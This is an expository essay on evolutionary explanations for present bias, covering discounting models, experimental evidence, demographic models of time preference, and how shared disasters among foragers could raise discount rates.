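# Evolutionary Explanations for Present Bias and Conflicting Motives

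## What is present bias, and what would explain its evolution?

Present bias is the extra weight that people and other animals give to whatever is available right now, beyond any steady preference for having things sooner. Someone with present bias may decide on Monday to start saving on Friday, mean it, and then spend the money on Friday. Economists and psychologists mostly study present bias by having subjects choose between a smaller reward that comes sooner and a larger one that comes later. Pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to take the smaller, sooner reward even when waiting would bring them more food overall, as Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?*, a comparison of how different sciences treat delay. People often do the same. They also report feeling torn while choosing and regretting the choice afterwards, which other animals cannot tell us about.

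Impatience is common among animals, which is a puzzle for evolutionary biology. An animal that regularly gives up food because it cannot wait would seem to leave fewer descendants than one that can.

### Discounting and preference reversal

To discount a reward is to value it less because it comes later, and the discount rate is the rate at which its value falls per unit of delay. Suppose the rate is the same at every delay. Then a reward of size A that arrives after D days has the value

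V = A × δᴰ

where δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of value that survives each day of waiting. This is exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics. It is a very compressed picture of a person. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out that the standard model packs all the different motives people have about time into this one number, so that a person who fears dying before the reward arrives and a person who simply hates waiting differ only in their δ.

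Hyperbolic discounting uses a different curve:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here k sets how steeply value drops. The discount rate at a delay of D days is k/(1 + kD), so it falls as the delay grows. With k = 0.2 per day, the rate is 20% a day at the start, 10% a day after five days, and under 3% a day after thirty.

If this person is offered 10 today or 15 in five days, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 15/(1 + 1) = 7.5, so the person takes the 10. If both options are delayed by another thirty days, the 10 is worth 10/7 = 1.43 and the 15 is worth 15/8 = 1.88, so the person prefers the 15. This is a preference reversal. The preference switches when the smaller reward is five days away and both rewards are worth 5. The table compares these values with those of an exponential discounter whose δ is 0.9.

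| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: 10 | Hyperbolic: 15, five days later | Exponential: 10 | Exponential: 15, five days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 8.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.90 | 5.23 |
| 30 | 1.43 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

An exponential discounter never switches preference as the rewards get closer, whatever the value of δ. The ratio of the value of the 15 to the value of the 10 is 15δᴰ⁺⁵/10δᴰ = 1.5δ⁵, which does not depend on D, the distance to the rewards. Anyone with a δ above about 0.922 prefers the 15 at every distance, and anyone below it always prefers the 10. This is a strong requirement. For example, an exponential discounter who prefers 10 units of satisfaction now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks (Crawford, 2012, *Behavioural Economics*, lecture slides).

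People's choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one often change when both are delayed by the same amount. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) describes an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma in which 82% of subjects preferred an imaginary $50 now to $55 in four weeks, while only 37% of another group preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30.

Economists usually write present bias in a simpler form than the hyperbola, with two parameters. If u₀ is what a person enjoys today, u₁ what she will enjoy tomorrow and so on, she values the whole sequence at

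u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The δ discounts rewards exponentially with delay, and β (beta) reduces the value of every reward that is not available today by one further fixed proportion. When β is 1, the formula is plain exponential discounting, and when β is below 1, the person has present bias. Suppose β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Then the person prefers 10 today to 15 in five days, because the 15 is worth only 0.6 × 15 = 9 to her now. If both rewards are delayed by a month, β applies to both, and she prefers the 15, which is now worth 9 against 6. A hyperbolic curve flattens gradually, whereas the beta-delta curve has one extra drop between today and any later date, so her preference switches only when the smaller reward is available immediately.

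### Impatience, falling rates and broken plans

Discussions of present bias mix up three things, and an explanation of one may not explain the others. The first is impatience, which is any discounting of later rewards. A very impatient person can prefer 10 sooner to 15 later however far off both are, and so never change her mind. The second is a discount rate that falls with delay, which makes a person less patient about near choices than about far ones. The third is time inconsistency, which is abandoning a plan without having learned anything unexpected, as when someone chooses the 15 a month ahead but takes the 10 when the day comes.

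In the worked example, the falling rate leads to broken plans only because the example assumes that the person applies the same formula every day, counting delay from that day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, made that assumption explicit by defining three properties. Preferences are stationary if, at one sitting, pushing two payments back by the same amount never changes which one the person prefers. They are time invariant if the person gives the same answer to the same choice, at the same delays, whatever the calendar date. They are time consistent if her ranking of two payments on fixed dates doesn't change as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. So a falling rate, which breaks stationarity, guarantees broken plans only for someone whose preferences are time invariant.

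A student who is not sure that an experimenter will come back next week takes $100 today over $105 in a week. But she prefers $105 in week five to $100 in week four, because an experimenter who is still paying in week four will probably pay in week five too. When week four arrives and the experimenter is there, she still chooses to wait, so her choices are consistent even though her discount rate falls with delay.

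Halevy tested how often time consistency goes with a discount rate that doesn't vary with delay. First-year students chose between $100 at once and sums from $99 to $110 a week later, and made the same choices for payments four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, they chose again. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 56 were time consistent, but 15 of those had initially shown a discount rate that varied with delay. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had initially shown no such variation. Only 3 of the 117 fitted the textbook account exactly, being more patient about the distant pair of payments and having the same preferences at both dates. The changes of mind did not run clearly one way. Of the 61, 37 became more impatient, a split that chance could produce, and Halevy suspects that some of those 37 were short of cash. The sums were small, and money is a poor test of temptation,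 but the result shows that asking people once about near and distant rewards reveals little about who will break a plan.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, make the same distinction in theoretical terms. "Hyperbolic discounting" can refer to a comparison across decision problems, such as a choice between 10 today and 15 next week compared with a choice between 10 next month and 15 the week after. It can also refer to one decision problem seen at different times. Their example of this, taken from O'Donoghue and Rabin, is a choice made in February between seven hours of tax paperwork on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Most people would choose April 1, but most would like to put it off as the day approaches. An explanation can fit one meaning but not the other. If an animal discounts because a reward may vanish while it waits, but does not know how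 high that danger is, it will be more patient about distant choices. But each week that passes without mishap is evidence that the danger is low, so the animal should grow more patient as the date nears, the reverse of the tax example.

Even a real change of mind need not be a mistake. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, where the date of a reward is uncertain, an animal that switches does better than one that holds out. Switching becomes a problem when a person would give something up to prevent it. In a 2018 review of choices over time, Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for any tendency to put present enjoyment first. They treat present bias as a special case, because many present-focused people are consistent and don't want to restrict their own future choices.

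People differ in whether they foresee a broken plan and in how they respond. The economist Robert Strotz described three types in the 1950s, which *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) restates. A "spendthrift" does not notice the problem and makes a new best plan at every moment. A "precommitter" binds herself, for instance by putting Christmas savings into an account she cannot touch. A "thrift" cannot bind herself, so she treats her later selves as other players in a game and picks a plan they will carry out. But in some problems with an immediate reward, a person who knows she will give in later gives in even earlier, and ends up worse off than the spendthrift.

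Present bias creates conflict between a person today and the same person next month, whereas feeling torn is a conflict between two motives at the same moment. Neither δ nor β represents this second kind of conflict.

### What discounting experiments measure

Some of the apparent preference for the present that evolution is meant to explain may instead come from the difficulty of the calculations. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found that common errors about lotteries, such as overweighting small chances, also appear when the experimenter removes the risk and leaves only the arithmetic. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, suggest that the same may be true of choices over time, since discount rates measured in the laboratory are often too high to be credible outside it.

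That is a guess by analogy, and the lottery result is disputed. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), commenting on the study, found that the 75% of subjects who got a comprehension question wrong drove the result; the rest mostly valued the riskless versions correctly. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the effect remains among the careful subjects when measured by the average instead of the median.

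*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) gives more direct evidence on delay. In it, people valued a sum such as $50 paid in twelve months, and also $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4% and paid at once. The second task involves no waiting and has a right answer, about $30.60. People undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times, which is the hyperbolic shape. Implied impatience fell 86% as strongly with the number of steps as it did with real delay. Fitting the beta-delta formula to the shrinking task gave a β of 0.85, which most economists would read as clear present bias. Probably few subjects confused shrinking with waiting, because this comparison uses only the task each person did first, and those who began with shrinking did not know that questions about delay were coming.

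Difficulty explains only part of this. Enke and colleagues also moved both payments four to six months into the future, just as we added thirty days to the 10 and the 15. With real delays, this made people somewhat more patient, by about four percentage points a year. In the shrinking task, it had the opposite effect. So the falling curve for money seems to be largely error, while the special pull of the present is real but much smaller than the curve suggests.

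Present bias also depends on what the reward is and how certain it is. Reddinger cites a pooled analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer that finds no present bias for money and a β between 0.90 and 0.99 for work. In Reddinger's own experiment, online workers divided 360 dull counting tasks between two Wednesdays, choosing once two days ahead and again on the first Wednesday. β was 0.581 when workers knew their choice would count, and 1.009, which indicates no present bias, when each choice had only a one in ten chance of counting. An evolutionary account should therefore focus on immediate, certain rewards that people actually consume, or chores they have to do, more than on curves fitted to choices about hypothetical money.

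### What an evolutionary explanation has to do

In its simplest form, fitness is the expected number of offspring of an individual with a given trait. Robson and Robalino give a small example. Option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B reverses these probabilities and averages 4/3. Individuals born preferring A multiply 1.25 times as fast as those born preferring B, so if the two groups start out equal in number, the first is about nine times as large after ten generations. Individuals born preferring A also out-reproduce those who have no built-in preference, try each option once and stick with whichever did better. One trial is so noisy that a third of these experimenters end up with B.

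One reason animals have appetites is that they have too few offspring to learn from experience which behaviours produce them. Selection instead favours a liking for things that led to offspring in the past, such as food and sex. These likings are tuned to the average case. Dasgupta and Maskin describe cravings and urges as dispositions that lead to the right choice in typical situations but can go wrong in unusual ones.

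Biologists distinguish between ultimate explanations of why selection favoured a trait and proximate explanations of how the brain produces it. A scan showing that impatient people have a stronger response to immediate rewards in some region of the brain would be a proximate finding, and would leave open whether that response was ever useful to anybody's ancestors. Likewise, a demographic model in which impatience is advantageous would not explain how neurons produce it. Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same behaviour, and they compete only when someone uses one kind to answer the question the other addresses.

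The candidate explanations for present bias and conflicting motives are these:

- Taking rewards early was good policy in past conditions, because those who waited often lost the reward or died first.
- Animals follow a rule of thumb that works well in the choices they usually face and misfires in the odd ones that experimenters set.
- Conditions have changed, so that a trait which served people who could not store food or trust a bank now serves their descendants badly. This is evolutionary mismatch.
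- The brain, or even the genome, contains competing systems with goals of their own, and behaviour depends on which one prevails.
- Selection could not build anything better, because a mind without the fault would cost too much or lies out of reach of small changes.

Several of these explanations can hold at once. For example, a rule of thumb may have worked well in the past but lead to bad choices today because conditions have changed. The last explanation is the hardest to test, because almost any flaw can be attributed to some limit. Dasgupta and Maskin face this problem when they ask why an animal does not lose an urge once it has learned that the urge is harming it. They call this "something of a puzzle", and suggest that a way to switch off the urge might take too many resources for a body to build, or that learning to avoid the temptation might be nearly as good.

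Broken plans are the hardest of the phenomena for any of these accounts to explain, since it is unclear what an animal gains by working against its own intentions. Plain impatience looks much easier to explain, because any chance of losing a reward while waiting is a reason to want it sooner. But according to Tannira and Bettencourt, the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those experimenters measure in humans and animals.

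## Why would natural selection favour any impatience at all?

A simple model of births and deaths shows how much impatience selection favours when an animal that delays breeding may die before it can breed. The model begins with offspring because selection acts through them. Food and money come in later, as things that help produce offspring.

### Counting births

Robson and Robalino model an animal that lives for at most three years and reproduces without sex, so its young inherit its timing of births exactly. They use three ages because that is the shortest life in which the discount rate could differ from one age to another. The animal has on average x₁ offspring at age 1, x₂ at age 2 and x₃ at age 3. It survives from birth to age 1 with probability S₀, from age 1 to age 2 with probability S₁, and from age 2 to age 3 with probability S₂. Births and deaths are independent across individuals,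 so in a large population the actual outcomes are close to the averages.

Let N₁(t), N₂(t) and N₃(t) be the numbers of one-, two- and three-year-olds in year t. Next year's one-year-olds are the survivors among this year's newborns:

N₁(t+1) = S₀[x₁N₁(t) + x₂N₂(t) + x₃N₃(t)]

The two-year-olds are last year's one-year-olds minus those that died, so N₂(t) = S₁N₁(t−1). In the same way, N₃(t) = S₁S₂N₁(t−2). Putting these into the first equation gives

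N₁(t+1) = S₀x₁N₁(t) + S₀S₁x₂N₁(t−1) + S₀S₁S₂x₃N₁(t−2)

Whatever mix of ages the population starts with, it settles into steady growth, multiplying by the same factor λ (lambda) every year. A λ of 1.02 means growth of 2% a year, and a λ of 1 means a constant population. In steady growth N₁(t) is N₁(t+1)/λ, N₁(t−1) is N₁(t+1)/λ², and so on, so dividing the whole equation by N₁(t+1) leaves

1 = S₀x₁/λ + S₀S₁x₂/λ² + S₀S₁S₂x₃/λ³

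Demographers call this the Euler-Lotka equation. Each term is the number of offspring a newborn can expect to have at one age, allowing for the chance that it dies first, divided by the factor by which the population has grown by then. The type with the highest λ eventually makes up almost the whole population, so λ measures fitness here.

Suppose that half of newborns survive their first year, that 80% of animals survive each later year, and that they have 0.4, 1.2 and 1 offspring at ages 1, 2 and 3. When λ is 1, the terms are 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. They add up to 1, so the population stays the same size. Now suppose a mutant has 0.1 more offspring at age 1 and 0.1 fewer at age 2. An animal that lives through all three years has as many young as before, but λ rises to about 1.005. After 500 years there are about eleven times as many mutants as at the start, but no more of the original type.

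### Growth plus mortality

How many extra births at age 2 would make up for one birth lost at age 1? For λ to stay the same, the loss in one term of the equation must match the gain in the next:

S₀ × (births lost at age 1)/λ = S₀S₁ × (births gained at age 2)/λ²

So the animal needs λ/S₁ births at age 2 to make up for each one it gives up at age 1. The same holds for any two neighbouring ages, with the survival probability between them in place of S₁. In the example the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so if waiting a year yields 25% more births, selection favours neither type.

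The natural logarithm of this ratio, λ/S, is a discount rate. It equals ln λ − ln S, the population's growth rate plus its mortality rate. In a population that grows by 1% a year and loses 2% of its adults a year, selection favours discounting births at about 3% a year. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, explain the sum as the rate at which an individual who delays a birth falls behind everyone else, since she may die while the others multiply.

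The mortality part is intuitive, and the economist Irving Fisher described it in 1930, but the growth part is less obvious. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, point out that a child born today can have children of her own by the time a delayed child arrives. If a population doubles every generation, a mother needs two births a generation from now to match one today, because by then one child born today would have become two. In a shrinking population, a later birth counts for more.

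The geneticist Ronald Fisher, also writing in 1930, compared population growth to compound interest in a passage reprinted in Collins (2013), *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*. He treated each birth as "the loaning to him of a life", which the child repays by having offspring. The population's growth rate is the interest rate at which the expected repayments are worth exactly one life at birth. Fisher saw a difficulty in that even in thinly settled countries, where populations grew fast, the growth rate was far below the interest that money earned.

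A more dangerous world does not automatically favour more impatience. Robson and Samuelson consider the case where survival is the same at every age, including infancy. The Euler-Lotka equation then contains the growth factor λ and the survival probability S only as the ratio λ/S, so birth rates alone determine the discount rate. If deaths rise and births stay the same, growth slows by exactly as much as mortality increases, and the discount rate, which is the sum of the two, does not change. It rises only if births also increase, as they must for a population to survive heavier mortality for long.

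Some patterns across species fit the idea that mortality matters. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev note that birds suffer less predation than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Birds also put more into maintaining their bodies, and may live even longer than lower predation alone would explain. Both parents commonly help to raise the young. But these patterns are evidence about how bodies and family life evolve, and only weak evidence about whether a bird will wait ten seconds for a second seed.

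### Reproductive value

Most rewards are not births but things like food, which often matters because it keeps an animal alive. To value such a reward, a biologist needs to know what being alive is worth at each age. Ronald Fisher measured this with reproductive value, the number of offspring an individual of a given age can still expect, with later births discounted at the population's growth rate.

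In the example, a three-year-old can expect 1 more offspring. A two-year-old can expect 1.2 this year and has an 80% chance of surviving to age three, so its total is 1.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A one-year-old can expect 0.4 this year and has an 80% chance of reaching age two, so its total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2. A newborn has a 50% chance of reaching age one, so it can expect 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Suppose that a meal raises an animal's chance of surviving the coming year by 10 percentage points. To a one-year-old, the meal is worth a tenth of the value of being two, which is 0.2 births. To a two-year-old, it is worth a tenth of the value of being three, which is 0.1 births. A one-year-old has only an 80% chance of surviving to eat next year's meal, so that meal is worth 0.08 births to it today. It should therefore prefer a meal now to two meals next year, even though 1.25 births next year would make up for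 one birth now. So the appropriate discount rate depends on what the reward does and on the animal's age, as well as on growth and mortality.

When food affects births instead, the model gives the exponential discounting familiar from economics. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev consider an animal dividing a fixed stock of food between two years of breeding. The division that maximises growth also maximises births in the first year plus births in the second, with the second multiplied by the chance of survival and divided by λ. If births rise with the square root of the food eaten, survival is 80% and the population is constant, the animal should eat about 61% of the food in the first year and 39% in the second.

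### Impatience without banks

That animal can store food, but hunter-gatherers mostly couldn't. They had to eat what they brought home soon or lose it, and they had no access to loans. If people couldn't trade food now for food later, it is hard to see how selection could have shaped their preferences about that trade.

Robson and Robalino argue that foragers made this trade by feeding one another. They use records from the Ache, Hiwi and Hadza, peoples who still lived by hunting and gathering in the twentieth century. Children in these groups eat more than they produce for many years, and adults produce the surplus that feeds them. Men's food production peaks well after their physical strength does, which suggests that the long childhood builds useful skills. Chimpanzees give their young little besides milk. The human arrangement depends on low mortality. When Robson and Robalino combine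 human food production and consumption with chimpanzee death rates, too few adults survive to feed the children.

A child who eats other people's food and later feeds other people's children has in effect taken out a loan and repaid it, although no food has been stored. The terms depend on how many people there are of each age. In the three-age example, for every 100 newborns there are 50 one-year-olds, 40 two-year-olds and 32 three-year-olds. If each one-year-old gives up one unit of food, each two-year-old can have 1.25 more. Selection trades births at age 1 for births at age 2 at the same rate. So if food does equal good at every age, the band grows fastest when everyone pools their food and shares it equally. Over a lifetime, each member then consumes as if she had saved and borrowed at a bank whose interest rate equalled the band's growth rate plus the mortality rate.

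This shows which arrangement would have grown fastest, but not why individuals kept to it. Robson and Robalino admit that it isn't obvious how selfish people could sustain such wide sharing, and note only that foragers did share. Selection could also act on an individual's patience only if she had some freedom to choose. The Ache had a little of this freedom because they owned tools such as bows and arrows privately, and making a good bow takes work now and brings in meat later. Animals face similar choices, because building a nest or a burrow means putting off eating.

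### From relatedness to an interest rate

Delayed rewards may also go to one's children. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled saving across generations and found that selection favours people who give every generation's wellbeing equal weight. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that the implied discount rate equals the long-run population growth rate. Hansson and Stuart used European growth since 1500 to estimate this rate at between zero and a few percent a year.

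Individual mortality does not affect this result, because if a parent dies, her children can still benefit from what she saved. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make the same point about family lines in *The Paradox of Doom*. In a family line of constant size, births replace deaths, so the only risk left to discount for is human extinction.

Hansson and Stuart had treated children as genetic copies of their parents. In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, replaced the copies with children who share half of a parent's genes. Suppose a mother can save something that will benefit her daughter one generation later, when the daughter is the age the mother is now. At that age the daughter's reproductive value will equal the mother's today, so the two cancel out. Population growth over most of human history was close to zero, so it drops out too.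 What remains is relatedness. A gene in the mother has only a one in two chance of being in the daughter, so the saving is worthwhile only if it at least doubles. With a generation of T years and an interest rate of i, the break-even condition is

eⁱᵀ = 2, so i = ln 2/T

Rogers took T to be 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, which gives 2.4% a year. He concluded that long-term interest rates should be around 2%, in reasonable agreement with observed rates.

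This result was striking because it used a fact about inheritance to derive a number that economists measure. Robson and Szentes (2008) showed that it does not follow, in a comment that borrowed Rogers's title, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. The formula assumes that mothers make this particular transfer and stop at the point where transferring a little more would not be worth it. But a mother of 20 who saves for her newborn has to wait 20 years for the child to reach her present age, and a mother of 30 has to wait 30. The first breaks even at an interest rate of 3.5% and the second at 2.3%, so no single rate can put both at their break-even points. If the market rate is 2.3%, the younger mother should not make the transfer at all, because her saving grows by a factor of only about 1.6 in 20 years and would have to double for her to break even.

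Robson and Szentes also built an example in which parents do save for their offspring. The offspring use the savings when they are younger than their parents were at the time of the gift, and there are no transfers between people at matching ages. The return that makes saving worthwhile then depends on how much food improves survival at each of the two ages, not on relatedness alone. They also found that Rogers's measure of reproductive value wrongly counts all newborns as equal, when a newborn with a gift from its parents has better prospects than one without. In their example, parents who followed this measure would save too little. Rogers had also left out the chance that the daughter dies before the benefit reaches her.

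Half-relatedness might even make people more patient. In the later model by Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, each parent divides resources between her own survival and that of her newborns. Because the newborns carry only half her genes, she keeps more for herself than an asexual parent would. Adults are then more likely to survive to the next year, so they have more reason to care about it.

### The gap between prediction and behaviour

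If mortality is constant, the ratio λ/S is also constant and discounting is exponential, with a β of 1, or no present bias. But Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards.

Letting mortality vary with age does not explain present bias. Adult mortality rises with age, so a person planning ahead should discount births in the distant future more steeply than those in the next few years, which is the opposite of hyperbolic discounting. Rogers did find a falling rate for young adults when he worked out how people should discount benefits to survival, assuming that each benefit could go to whichever family member would gain most from it. A woman of 20 should then discount at 5.9% a year between 20 and 25 but at only 1.2% between 30 and 35, because by then her children can receive the benefit in her place.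 This could look like hyperbolic discounting to an experimenter who tested her only once, but when she is 30 she will still discount those later years at about 1.2%. Her discount rates depend on how old she will be and hardly at all on how far off the reward is, so she does not change her mind as it gets closer. In Halevy's terms, her preferences are time consistent but not time invariant.

The model also predicts too little impatience. Population growth can add almost nothing to the predicted discount rate, because a band of 1,000 people growing at 1% a year would number more than 10⁴⁶ after ten thousand years, and the human line is far older than that. The predicted rate therefore depends almost entirely on mortality. Robson and Samuelson take their mortality figures from Gurven and Kaplan's *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (2007), whose estimates run from about 1% a year for ten-year-olds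 to 4% for sixty-year-olds. Measured discount rates are much higher, and Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of 12% to 20% a year from studies of people today.

*Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) pooled 927 estimates of discount rates from 56 experimental studies. The simple average was 80% a year. Part of that comes from selective reporting, because researchers tend to drop negative or near-zero estimates as implausible but keep ones that are too high. Correcting for this lowered the mean to 33%. Three other correction methods gave 28%, 25% and 15%, so 33% is at the high end of the plausible averages. Laboratory experiments produced higher rates than field experiments.

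This table shows what each rate implies for a reward of 100 that arrives in ten years.

| Annual discount rate | Source of the rate | Value now of 100 in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Within the range of hunter-gatherer mortality | 82 |
| 4% | Hunter-gatherer mortality at age sixty | 68 |
| 5% | Typical macroeconomic models, according to Growiec and Prettner | 61 |
| 12% to 20% | Estimates cited by Robson and Samuelson | 32 to 16 |
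| 33% | Experiments pooled by Matousek and colleagues | 6 |

The size of the gap between mortality and discount rates depends on which measured discount rate is right. At most ages, mortality is a few percentage points below the 5% rate used in macroeconomic models. It is lower than the experimental rates by a factor of ten or more, although calculation errors probably inflate those rates. The mismatch is clearer over short delays. Someone who discounts at 4% a year should accept $100.08 next week in place of $100 today.

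No plausible death rate could account for the impatience measured in experiments, even though researchers still disagree about how often our ancestors died. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007) reports high death rates among Hiwi adults, but if 20% of people died every year at every age, fewer than 4% of newborns would reach fifteen, and a woman would have to bear about 28 daughters for one to live that long.

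Changes in income over a lifetime could explain some of the gap. In the model by Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, young parents have little to give their newborns, so an extra unit of food does more good now than it would later, when the parents are better off. Young adults should therefore look too impatient for their low death rates, and older adults, whose output is falling, should look too patient for theirs. This fits some observations, but incomes change over years, which is too slow to explain why someone would treat today so differently from next week. The growth-plus-mortality rule also assumes that individuals' deaths are independent, and Robson and Samuelson find that the discount rate is higher if disasters raise everyone's risk of death at once.

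## Can shared disasters explain higher discount rates?

The growth-plus-mortality rule assumes that individuals die independently, but a drought or an epidemic can kill many of them in the same year. Economists call a risk idiosyncratic if it strikes individuals separately and aggregate if it strikes a whole population together. A population facing idiosyncratic risk and one facing aggregate risk can grow at very different rates, even if their members face identical odds.

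### Why shared risks slow growth

Suppose an individual leaves an average of 1.5 individuals after a good year and 0.6 after a bad one, counting itself if it survives, and that good and bad years are equally likely. The average across the two is 1.05. If each individual's luck is independent, about half of a large population does well each year, so the population grows by 5% a year and is 1.63 times as large after ten years. If everyone has the same luck, a population of 100 grows to 150 in a good year and falls to 90 in the bad year that follows. After five good years and five bad ones, in any order, 59 remain.

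Independent risks average out across individuals within each year, but shared risks multiply from one year to the next, so long-run growth under shared risk depends on the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors. If factors of 1.5 and 0.6 are equally likely, that mean is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. The long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms, (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −5% a year.

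*Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) gives an extreme case in which each person has either no children or two, with equal chance. If these outcomes are independent, a large population stays about the same size. If everyone in a generation has the same outcome, the population dies out the first time nobody has children. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten generations, and if it does, it will be 1,024 times as large. The expected population size therefore stays constant, but the population almost always dies out.

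The order of good and bad years does matter when animals breed only at certain ages. Robson and Samuelson describe animals that breed only at age two and have eight young in a good year and none in a bad one. If good and bad years strictly alternate, some family lines always breed in good years, and the population multiplies by about 2.8 each year. With four young every year, it would double annually. So the penalty for shared risk depends on bad years coming unpredictably.

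A shared gamble can also be worth taking if only some individuals take it. Suppose individuals in the first example can also choose a safe option and exactly replace themselves. A population that always plays safe stays constant, and one that always gambles shrinks by 5% a year. If a quarter of each generation gambles and the rest play safe, the population grows by 12.5% in good years and shrinks by 10% in bad ones, so in the long run it grows by about 0.6% a year. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) shows that the fastest-growing population under shared risk is one whose members differ in how much of that risk they will tolerate.

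### Discounting when everyone is at risk

Robson and Samuelson applied this to the timing of births. In their simplest case, survival varies from year to year but is the same at every age, including infancy. A disaster that kills 40% of one-year-olds also kills 40% of two-year-olds and newborns. The population shrinks, but its mix of ages stays the same. Early and late breeders lose the same share, so the disaster does not change how many later births make up for an earlier one.

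Let B be the growth rate that the population would have if nobody died, which depends only on how many offspring animals have at each age. Let S be the share that survives a given year. Then

- with independent deaths, growth = B + ln(average S)
- with shared deaths, growth = B + average of ln S

The discount rate is B whether deaths are independent or shared, but shared deaths reduce growth because the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. When deaths are shared, the discount rate is therefore higher than the actual growth rate plus the average individual's risk of death.

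Collins describes a sawtooth pattern in which the population grows for long periods and then drops suddenly. Robson and Samuelson connect this pattern to a puzzle in Gurven and Kaplan's data on hunter-gatherers. These groups often grow by more than 2% a year today, which cannot have been normal in prehistory. Either they are unlike our ancestors, or our ancestors also grew quickly for long stretches and then crashed. If crashes hit every type equally, each type's relative success depends on how fast it grows between crashes.

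### The Ache calculation

Robson and Robalino estimate how large this effect could have been, using birth rates for the Ache of Paraguay. They assume that a woman can give birth from age 15 to age 45 and has on average 0.15 daughters a year. They count only daughters because their model has one sex. If nobody died, the growth factor λ would satisfy

1 = 0.15/λ¹⁵ + 0.15/λ¹⁶ + … + 0.15/λ⁴⁵

which gives λ = 1.057, or growth of about 5.5% a year. At that rate, a population doubles every 13 years. Long-run growth must have been close to zero, so the average of ln S has to be about −5.5%. Robson and Robalino assume that accidents and ordinary disease kill 2% of people in a normal year, and that each year also brings a 5% chance of a disaster that kills half of the population. The average of ln S is then

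0.05 × ln 0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.02) = −0.035 − 0.019 = −0.054

This nearly cancels the 5.5%, so the population barely grows in the long run, but selection favours discounting births at about 5.5% a year. Robson and Robalino also give a version with rarer and deadlier disasters.

| | Disaster kills half | Disaster kills 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster each year | 5% | 1% |
| An individual's average yearly chance of dying | 4.4% | 3.0% |
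| Long-run growth | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Discount rate | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Discount rate in excess of growth plus chance of dying | about 1 point | about 2.5 points |

In the version where disasters kill half, most of the rise from 2% to 5.5% comes from the deaths themselves, which bring the average chance of dying to 4.4%. The fact that these deaths are shared adds only about one point. Sharing matters much more in the version where disasters kill 97%, because those disasters add only one point to the average chance of dying but take 3.5 points off growth.

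Robson and Robalino suggest that disasters with a 1% yearly chance could have left no trace in the geological record. Disasters that halve the population would be harder to miss. If they had a 5% chance of happening each year, anthropologists who followed a people for fifty years would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. The explanation also requires disasters to strike everybody at once. If drought emptied one valley while the next had rain, survivors from the second valley could resettle the first, and some of the risk would average out.

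The calculation also assumes that children are no more likely to die than adults. If half of all children died before fifteen and adults died at 2% a year, the same birth rates would give growth of about 2% a year between disasters. Adults should then discount births at about 4% instead of 5.5%, and shared disasters would have to offset only two percentage points of growth.

As evidence that very severe disasters happened, Robson and Robalino cite a 2023 genetic study by Hu and colleagues. By their account, it found that somewhat less than a million years ago the human line fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 and stayed there for some 100,000 years. An earlier genetic study, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, put a fall at a similar date, 0.98 million years ago. But that study assumed a drop to an effective population of 10,000, ten times as many, and estimated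 only when it happened. (The effective population is roughly the number of breeding individuals that would account for the genetic diversity we see today.)

Even if Hu and colleagues are right, one such crash gives the argument little support. A hundredfold fall lowers the logarithm of population size by ln 100, or about 4.6. Spread over a million years, that lowers growth by about 0.0005% a year, while the Ache calculation requires a reduction of about 3.5%. Crashes of that size would have to happen roughly every 130 years to produce it. A population that stays small for 100,000 years also doesn't fit the model, in which the population starts to recover the year after each disaster.

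Robson and Robalino claim only that a rate of 5.5% would be close to the 5% that macroeconomic models typically use. Matousek and colleagues found an average rate of 33% in experiments, which is six times 5.5%. Shared disasters make almost no difference over short delays. If the rate rises from 4% to 5.5% a year, the extra money someone should ask for to wait a week for $100 rises from 8 cents to 11 cents.

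### A discount rate that falls with age

The cases so far assume that disasters hit every age equally, and the discount rate is constant. Robson and Samuelson also consider shocks that differ somewhat between ages, as when an epidemic is worse for the old or predators take more of the young. They assume that survival varies by the same amount at every age but is not perfectly correlated across ages. The discount rate then falls with age.

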